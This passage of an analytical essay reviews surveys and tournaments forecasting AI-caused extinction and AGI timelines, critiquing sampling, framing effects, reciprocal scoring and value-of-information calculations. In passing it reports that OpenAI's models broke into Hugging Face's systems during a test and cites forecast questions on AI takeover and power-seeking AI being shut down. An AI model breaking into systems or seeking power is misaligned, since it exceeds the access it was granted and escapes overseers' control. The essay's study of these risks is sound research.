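The AGI question was clearer, but it included manual jobs, which pushed the dates later. One respondent thought such jobs make up more than a tenth of roles in the 2025 economy, so AI couldn't pass the survey's 90% threshold without capable robots. Another said their dates would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer jobs.

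People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the AGI date and the risk estimate was −0.25, with a 95% confidence interval, based on 59 people, from about −0.48 to just above zero.

The way people enter the field may hide part of any real link between early AGI dates and high risk estimates. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 probably won't devote a career to the problem unless they think it very dangerous, while someone who expects it in 2028 might do so even if they think the danger is moderate. People who think AGI is both distant and safe are unlikely to attend. Without them, late dates go together with high risk estimates more often than they would among AI researchers in general.

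### Who attended and what they had read

When the organisers published the results, critics objected to their description of the respondents as the leaders and key thinkers of AI safety. One said the organisers had chosen people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Another said the respondents might not include the strongest critics of the consensus from groups such as MIRI, campaigners for an AI pause, and academic machine-learning researchers. A third noted that people who worry about present-day AI but don't expect AGI soon tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

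Including more of the missing people from MIRI would probably have raised the median risk, while including more academics would probably have lowered it. The published figures also cover only people who agreed to share their answers, and someone with an extreme estimate might have kept it private. During the discussion of Bensinger's survey, one researcher recalled feeling uneasy about entering 65% in an earlier questionnaire where they expected well-regarded colleagues to say 10%. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny could feel just as uneasy at a summit on existential risk.

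The first critic also complained about the reading list. Several widely read memos argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize power. Afterwards, 43 of the 59 survey respondents said the field should devote more resources to the problem. The critic considered this an echo chamber, in which organisers invite sympathetic people, give them an argument to read and report that the invitees agree with it.

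An organiser accepted that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk and that some had answered after reading the memos. But the organiser thought many had answered before seeing the memos or the full agenda, and said that attendees' votes had soon replaced the organisers' recommendations. Disagreements about resources were also part of the reason for running the survey. The reply is reasonable, though the organiser admitted to not having the full data, and comparing early answers with late ones would have tested it. The objection matters most for the question about resources, since a memo about dictators is unlikely to have changed many people's predicted dates for AGI.

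### What survives a selected sample

The Summit survey is worth considering despite who was in it, but its 25% figure should not be quoted as what experts believe. AI Impacts' closest question was about extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years, and 41% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. At the Summit, at least three quarters of respondents gave 10% or more. Selection alone could explain this gap. To turn 41% into 75%, people with the higher estimates need to be only about four times as likely as everyone else to end up in the sample (41 × 4.3 is about 176, and 176 is 75% of 176 + 59), which seems modest for a meeting about existential risk. Safety researchers may still know something that others don't, but the survey can't be used to tell whether they do.

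The disagreement among attendees is a more reliable finding. Inviting like-minded people should narrow the range of answers, yet theirs still ran from 5% to 95%. For the same reason, their agreement about AGI is weaker evidence. Half of them expected AGI to become 50% likely by a date between 2031 and 2036, but people who expect AGI in 2070 had little reason to join the field.

At least three quarters of the survey's respondents put the probability of doom at 50% or less, despite having been selected for concern. This is good evidence against the popular view that AI safety researchers all regard doom as nearly certain. The share might have been lower if the organisers had invited many more people from MIRI, so the finding applies to this part of the field, not all of it.

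### National security professionals

Officials are a useful comparison with researchers because they have different reasons for thinking about AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. About 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and the group included retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council.

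IST recruited respondents through its professional networks and then through referrals from earlier respondents. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a survey that took 30 to 50 minutes. Sixteen people answered in an interview. The Future of Life Institute supported the project. It hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely.

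These people are also selected for their interest in AI, though less strongly than the Summit's attendees. More than 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. In a foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, say that the sample size of over 100 was meant to ensure the group was not "overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces random error, but a thousand people recruited through the same networks would still have left out the same kinds of people. According to the survey's own limitations section, however, it probably over-represents people who see AI as an important policy issue.

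The median respondent expected AGI-like systems by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. The survey defined these systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, but did not require them to automate physical jobs. Allowing for the Summit attendee's one to three years, the two groups' dates are about as close as the medians suggest. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty people said it would never arrive.

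Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find it reassuring that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters. But one of the two forecasts they cite is for Metaculus' question on "weak" AGI, which is a much easier target. Some respondents also had difficulty with the format. Seventeen gave their 10%, 50% and 90% dates in an impossible order, so the analysts kept only their 50% dates.

Respondents disagreed widely about loss of control. The median probability that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. At least half of respondents therefore gave it a chance of one in three or less, which contradicts Tkeshelashvili's statement at the launch that they were "very confident" this would happen, quoted by Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial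 Intelligence*.

It is also unclear what the respondents were predicting. Some may have imagined AI systems permanently escaping human authority, and others a single agent acting outside human control on a company's network. The latter may already have happened. Days after the survey closed on July 15, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

The respondents' answers about worse outcomes suggest that many took "loss of control" to mean something fairly limited. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. The format may account for part of the difference, because respondents typed in a number for loss of control but chose from ranges for the other two questions. Even so, it would be very misleading to compare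 their 33% with the Summit's 25% as if both measured the same risk.

### How much risk is acceptable

IST also asked respondents how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The survey's foreword compares this to the decision the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to weigh the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere before deciding whether to go on. About 35% of respondents chose less than 1%, while 26% chose 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a figure.

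These percentages express judgments about how much risk is tolerable, even though they look like forecasts. Two officials might agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% but disagree about whether that is tolerable, perhaps because one of them is more afraid of China leading in AI. No future event could show that either had set the wrong limit, so their answers can't be graded with a scoring rule.

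IST compared each person's forecast of the risk of catastrophe with the highest risk they would accept. It reports that 61% put the risk at or above their limit, and the foreword calls this a majority of respondents. But only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers. If both are between 1% and 5%, for example, we can't tell which is higher. The other 25, or 45% of the 56, clearly thought the risk exceeded their limit, so the report is wrong when it states elsewhere that most respondents rated the risk above their threshold.

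That is still a lot of officials and experts who think their country is taking too much risk, but they don't necessarily want it to stop. Someone could consider a 5% risk unacceptable and also believe the risk would be 8% if America slowed down and a less careful country took the lead.

Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* summarises a second survey, in which the Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign policy experts about the world in 2035, but it reports no AGI date or probability of catastrophe. Both surveys cover institutional readiness. Only 5% of the Council's experts expected domestic regulators and courts to keep pace with AI, and 48% of IST's respondents named legal and regulatory frameworks among the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. More than 70% of the Council's experts also called a serious AI accident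 the most likely trigger for change, but this figure is not an estimate of the probability of an accident.

### Probabilities volunteered in public

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Over the next two days, many researchers at the leading AI companies replied in agreement. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) and *The AI Apocalypse?* (Zeteo, 2026) collected some of their statements.

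| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Possibly the next few years | None given |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Literal extinction | None given | Doesn't know |

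The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. A month earlier, he had given CNN a range of 10% to 20% and called such numbers a wild guess, according to Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Scribner adds that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, depending on who is speaking.

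Estimates from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, show how much the choice of event matters even for one person. In September he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The same month he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). The two figures are consistent if a takeover requires such a system and would follow in about 30% of the cases where one exists.

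Christiano's 10% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" are not directly comparable, because Christiano's estimate covers one year and Hubinger's covers ten. A constant risk of 10% a year would come to 65% over a decade. However, Hubinger's estimate is for a more extreme event, since an AI could take over without killing everyone.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how many of these researchers' colleagues share their view. Of the 350 people IST invited, 111 replied, but the posts on X have no comparable response rate. Suppose a company has 2,000 technical staff and only 1% of them think extinction is likely enough to warn about. Those twenty people would be more than enough to fill a news article, and the article might look the same if 80% of the staff agreed with them. Colleagues who consider the risk negligible had little reason to join a thread about it, and journalists looking for warnings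 had no reason to quote them.

The replies were not independent either. Hubinger was replying to Coxon, and Wolfe replied to Hubinger after seeing the 10% figure. Survey respondents can at least give their numbers before seeing anyone else's.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the warning. Critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. That charge fits Coxon poorly, since he had just resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Named statements have an advantage over anonymous surveys because the speakers risk their reputations and readers can see what they work on. VandeHei and Allen add that insiders see models the public doesn't. This is a reason to listen to them, but it doesn't make their posts an estimate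 for the industry.

Marks said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. AI Impacts found nearly the opposite among published researchers, with the longest-serving somewhat less concerned than the rest. Both could be true, since the most senior people at an AI company may be quite unlike the most experienced people in universities. A company could easily test Marks's claim by anonymously asking all its technical staff for the probability of one clearly defined event by a fixed date.

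## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: experts against superforecasters

The surveys of AI researchers, safety leaders and officials didn't require people to defend their answers to anyone who disagreed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters debate threats to humanity for four months. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

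### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the tournament's design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which counted as experts. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach and willing to take part. According to figures in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from where the organisers found their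 experts. The superforecasters selected themselves too. Three told Karger they wouldn't join because they thought the risks weren't real, so a fuller sample might have given even lower estimates.

Participants first made their forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then revised them in teams made up of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw what the other teams had concluded. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

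Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. A catastrophe meant that at least 10% of the world's population died within five years. Extinction also included the population falling below 5,000.

The organisers paid cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments the most useful. They also set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Paying for accuracy doesn't work for forecasts about 2100, because few people will put in more effort for a reward they won't live to receive.

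### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way around this problem. Organisers split skilled forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. They can score the forecasts as soon as everyone has answered. If you expect the other group to study the question carefully and report what they find, your best way to predict their median is to do the same.

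But forecasters could also win by all being lazy. In one of the paper's examples, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. Lazy answers no longer win if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work and believes that anyone who does it will reach the same number.

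The second condition is hard to meet for AI risk. Experts and superforecasters discussed it for months, and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight. A forecaster who wants to win therefore has to know which group's estimates they are predicting, and they can't work that out by thinking harder about AI.

The paper's mathematical model also shows when forecasters would conform. A forecaster's penalty has two main parts: α times the squared distance between the forecast and the truth, and π times the squared distance between the forecast and other people's average. Here α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. The best forecast is then

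f = (α × estimate of the truth + π × estimate of others' average) / (α + π)

In the model, everyone receives unbiased evidence, so a forecaster expects the others' average to match their own estimate and reports that estimate. But suppose Hannah thinks the risk of extinction is 10% and expects the others to say 1%. She should report 5.5% if she cares equally about the truth and the prize, and 1% if she cares only about the prize.

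Karger and colleagues reply that it makes little sense to expect bias from people with a strong record. They also think large teams solve the problem of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it should use it. This is a good answer when people disagree because some of them lack a fact, but it helps much less when everyone has read the same arguments about AI and disagrees about how convincing they are.

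The tournament partly avoided the problem by asking for three numbers on each long-range question. Participants first gave their own probability, for which they received no reward, and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, with rewards for those predictions. The headline results are people's own probabilities, so nobody had a financial reason to shade them towards the group or to get them right. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists reciprocal scoring among the features that set the tournament apart from other forecasts, but this advantage hardly applies to the headline results.

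Some evidence suggests that the method works over short periods. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups. People in the first could win $100 for coming closest to the truth, those in the second for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and those in the third only by lottery. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did about equally well and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the first group did slightly better than the second.

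The superforecasters were more accurate than any of these groups on the main measure, so people who tried to predict the panel's forecasts had a target close to the truth. Nobody knows whether the panel's forecasts of extinction by 2100 are also close to the truth. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that predicting opinions is only a "silver-standard" test, an imperfect substitute for predicting events.

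The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This does not necessarily mean that better forecasters are less worried, because superforecasters got higher scores by being better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom have discussed forecasts together for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. People also tend to assume that others share their views, which helps anyone whose own view is near the median.

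### Where the two groups ended up

These are the final medians for events by 2100. In the first two rows, "experts" means the experts from all subjects. In the other rows, it means only specialists in the risk being forecast.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
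| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The last row suggests that experts don't give higher numbers for everything. Both groups could use the long record of asteroid impacts to reach nearly the same answer, and they disagreed most about risks with no such record.

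The size of the disagreement also depends on how you measure it. For AI-caused extinction, the groups are less than three percentage points apart. But a cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, so eliminating the risk is worth eight times as much with the experts' figure as with the superforecasters'.

Both groups expected AI to become very capable this century. According to Karger, those who worried less tended to expect progress to slow down, were more hopeful about alignment, and thought people would decline to use dangerous systems. AI experts also gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, compared with about 3% from superforecasters.

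However, some of the AI experts' medians come from very few people. The 25% in Hadshar's comparison is the median of just five experts' answers. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in a survey after the tournament, their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%.

### What four months of argument changed

During the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved, but the experts' final median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups moved closer on few other questions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash".

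Even the small movement may not be due to persuasion. Karger mentions that news about AI safety during those months could have reassured the experts. Also, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Suppose seven experts start at 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 15% and 30%, with a median of 6%. If the two most worried leave, the median falls to 3% without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that dropouts affected the final figures much, because the people who stayed hardly changed their views, but agrees that the dropouts make persuasion harder to measure.

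Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the lack of movement makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed than if they were weighing the evidence methodically. They think this bias is easier to sustain when nobody will check the forecast for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

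This is plausible but not the only explanation. Even a rational forecaster who had heard the main arguments about AI risk before the tournament would have little reason to change their estimate after hearing them again. People can also agree about the next two years and honestly disagree about the next eighty. Overestimating how many people agree with you is a bias, but it doesn't show that your own estimate is wrong.

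The quality of the debate is another possible reason. Karger read along and thought some exchanges were excellent but others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one typical exchange, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk, and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained that replies could take more than a week, that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, and that written threads were a poor way to find out why people disagreed. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. The institute later ran a smaller study of why sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree.

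### Asking whether Nick Bostrom will say so

One of the tournament's questions about AGI didn't define it. It asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who surveyed AI experts with Müller in 2012 and 2013, will affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters (27–32 people) | All experts (12–15) | AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
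| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

With Bostrom as the judge, the organisers don't have to write a definition of AGI that might look misguided in 2050. But forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgement as well as progress in AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI, by their own standard, will exist by 2050. They think Bostrom would declare AGI with 90% probability if that standard were met and 15% if it weren't. Their answer should be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 22.5%, and more than half of it comes from cases in which they think Bostrom would be wrong.

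The 75% forecast for 2100, the longest horizon, is even stranger because Bostrom, who was born in 1973, would be 127. The forecast makes sense only if someone can stand in for him or if forecasters treated his name as shorthand for AGI's arrival.

The wording seems to have made a large difference. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 13% chance that AGI will exist by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would. A straight line between their Bostrom forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070. The two figures needn't contradict each other, because the survey's definition is demanding and more than twice as many superforecasters answered it as made the Bostrom forecasts. But superforecasters gave the lower figure even though they answered the survey between November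 2022 and February 2023, just as ChatGPT was making many people expect AGI sooner.

For a third question, participants forecast when a single AI system would meet a checklist: pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to catch it out, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. The superforecasters therefore gave advanced AI even odds of arriving by 2060 when it was defined by the checklist, by about 2077 when Bostrom was the judge (again by linear interpolation), and by some date well after 2070 when they had to imagine AI replacing human labour.

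Hadshar acknowledges that some answers are inconsistent even within the later survey. About 36% of experts gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, but 61% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later.

Participants stopped updating these forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The superforecasters' 1% for 2030 looks very low beside Metaculus forecasters' median of November 2030 for their more demanding AGI question. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because the superforecasters were predicting Bostrom's opinion.

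### Two percent or one in 30 million

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates who were neither experts nor superforecasters. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the experts' and the superforecasters'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether months of work with specialists had taught the organisers anything that a quick online survey couldn't.

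The organisers then gave the same pool of people a different form. The form listed ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents completed the phrase "1 in X" for each risk.

| Median by 2100 | In percent | As "1 in X", with examples | Reduction |
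|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

This is by far the largest framing effect in the AI risk research covered so far. In the AI Impacts survey, changing the question altered the mean probability of extinction by a factor of about two. But the second form here both changed the response format and added examples, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The examples clearly mattered, because when the organisers removed the rarest ones and asked again, several people chose the lowest number still on the list.

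Respondents don't seem to have held either belief before they saw the form. Someone who really thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction should consider that 6,000 times as likely as a given person dying from lightning, and someone who really thinks the chance is 1 in 30 million should consider it a third as likely as a randomly chosen newborn becoming president. Many respondents would probably reject both comparisons. They may have had only a vague sense that extinction was unlikely, which is natural to express as 2% when answering in percent, or as a number near the bottom of the list when the list goes down to one in millions.

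In the tournament, experts and superforecasters put extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The public's "1 in X" figure for extinction from all causes is 600 times smaller. If the tournament's estimate for natural causes is anywhere near right, the "1 in X" form made people far too optimistic, and the lower figures it produced should not be treated as the corrected ones.

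Examples can still help when people have something to compare them with. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed lower than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's answer, and everyone knows something about bees and lightning, but nobody has comparable experience of AI wiping out humanity.

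As of September 2024, the organisers hadn't tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their answers by a factor of several hundred. The tournament's reading material on AI risk also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and this may have influenced participants much as the list of rare events influenced the public.

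Even skilled forecasters seem to find very small probabilities difficult. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that some participants put the risk of extinction at exactly zero, and that most of them were superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change their minds, so they probably meant a chance too small to be worth writing down. Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues had recommended letting participants practise with probabilities below 1%. Karger later said that the tournament had "largely papered over" the question of how best to ask for such low probabilities. The institute has since begun testing different formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as lightning and bee stings. The tests should show which format is more accurate for those events, though not necessarily for extinction.

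### The first forecasts to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released that September. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

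| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. One piece favours the experts by roughly 3 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the four ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

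The experts lost their advantage on other subjects. Climate experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their own field than outsiders did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

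Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant did far better than members of the public but worse than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did better partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

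The people who did best on these questions disagreed about extinction, and the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero. One reason is that people with very different fears about AI had made similar short-range forecasts, so neither side could turn out much more accurate. Their disagreement about 2100 depends on things that test scores don't measure, such as whether governments regulate AI well and whether alignment methods work on much more powerful systems.

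Superforecasters who underestimated AI progress might be expected to worry more now, and their answers suggest this. In the survey after the tournament, they gave a median chance of 1% for human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, which most of them thought unlikely. That is more than four times the same people's tournament median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI, which didn't assume AGI. The comparison is a little rough because the later question didn't say that AI had to be the cause. The AI experts' median on the same assumption was 6%, so the two groups would still disagree widely about the risk even if they agreed that AGI was coming.

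The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. If he has, the AI experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. But only five AI experts answered that question, and a better forecast of AGI's arrival would not show that their 3% forecast for extinction was also better.

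## Conditional trees and the calculation of value of information

Four months of argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament barely changed either side's views, and the question they argued about won't resolve until 2100. A crux is a question whose answer would noticeably change someone's estimate of a larger question. Cruxes that resolve sooner could therefore show who ought to change their mind. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute searched for cruxes about AI-caused extinction and measured how much each one matters.

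### From interviews to questions

The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The institute interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewers first asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, using the tournament's definition. They then asked for an event that the interviewee thought had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and that would raise this probability a lot. The interviewee suggested several, picked the best one and said how likely extinction would be if it happened. Interviewers repeated the exercise for later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The answers formed a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event branches into Yes and No and changes the probability of the final outcome. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas became one of the project's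 most valuable questions.

Most of the ideas were too vague to judge, so a team at the institute rewrote them as 75 questions with resolution criteria. One interviewee imagined AI leaving many people without control over their own lives. The team turned this into a question that resolves Yes if, by 2030, AI systems do any of five things in some country, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

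The institute's funders and contacts recommended the experts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. This skew would be a serious flaw in an opinion poll, but it matters less when the aim is to collect good questions. A bigger problem is that interviewers usually asked for events that would make people more worried, so probably too few of the questions could reassure them.

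Eight superforecasters, one of whom lacks the official title but has a similar record, then estimated answers to all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The institute used these estimates and ratings from five people standing in for worried experts to choose 11 questions for a longer survey, and later added two more. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also took the survey, but each saw only three or six questions, so no question has more than six expert answers. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a probability of 0.25% and the experts 16.8%.

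### One tree, branch by branch

Only the superforecasters had time to help build a full tree. The institute took four of their top questions, which can resolve in 16 combinations of Yes and No. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction given that combination.

A simplified version of the tree has two questions. The first is whether, by 2030, a panel of experts will think that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will become fairly cheap to make. The second is whether, by 2050, AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world will respond so badly that the risk of a repeat is no lower. The tree starts from an average extinction probability of 0.94%. The probability rises to 6.21% if both events happen and falls by about half if neither does.

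The probabilities at the ends of the branches, weighted by how likely each branch is, must average to the initial 0.94%. The superforecasters gave the worst branch a 2.82% chance and put the risk in that branch at 6.21%, so it contributes 0.0282 × 6.21%, or about 0.18 percentage points, almost a fifth of the total risk. The other branches together average (0.94 − 0.18) / 0.9718, or about 0.8%, so learning that the two disasters didn't both happen should reassure a superforecaster only slightly.

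The full tree adds two more questions: whether AI locks people out of control, and whether developers have to shut down an AI that seeks power. If all four events happen, the risk rises to about 10%, which is 10.7 times its starting level. Even then, the superforecasters would be less worried, on average, than the experts already were. If none happens, the risk falls to about 0.3%.

The starting figure of 0.94% is unstable, since the group's average was 0.25% about eight months earlier. Most of the increase came from one person, whose estimate rose from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say that recent events or working through the scenarios may have changed people's minds.

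### Deriving value of information

Value of information (VOI) is a measure for ranking cruxes that accounts for both how much an answer would change a forecast and how likely that answer is. It is the score a forecaster expects on the ultimate question after learning the crux's answer, minus the score they expect before learning it.

Let p be the forecaster's probability of the ultimate event, here extinction. Let q be the probability that the crux resolves Yes, p₁ the probability of extinction after a Yes, and p₀ the probability after a No. A consistent forecaster's beliefs satisfy

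p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, giving it 50% earns −1 and giving it 25% earns −2, so higher scores are better. Someone who believes p and reports it expects a score of p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). Reversing the sign gives the entropy H(p), a measure of uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The gain in expected score is therefore the expected fall in entropy:

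Logarithmic VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

The Brier score gives a different formula. Someone who reports p expects a penalty of p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Subtracting the expected penalty after learning the answer from the expected penalty before leaves the expected squared change in probability:

Quadratic VOI = q × (p₁ − p)² + (1 − q) × (p₀ − p)²

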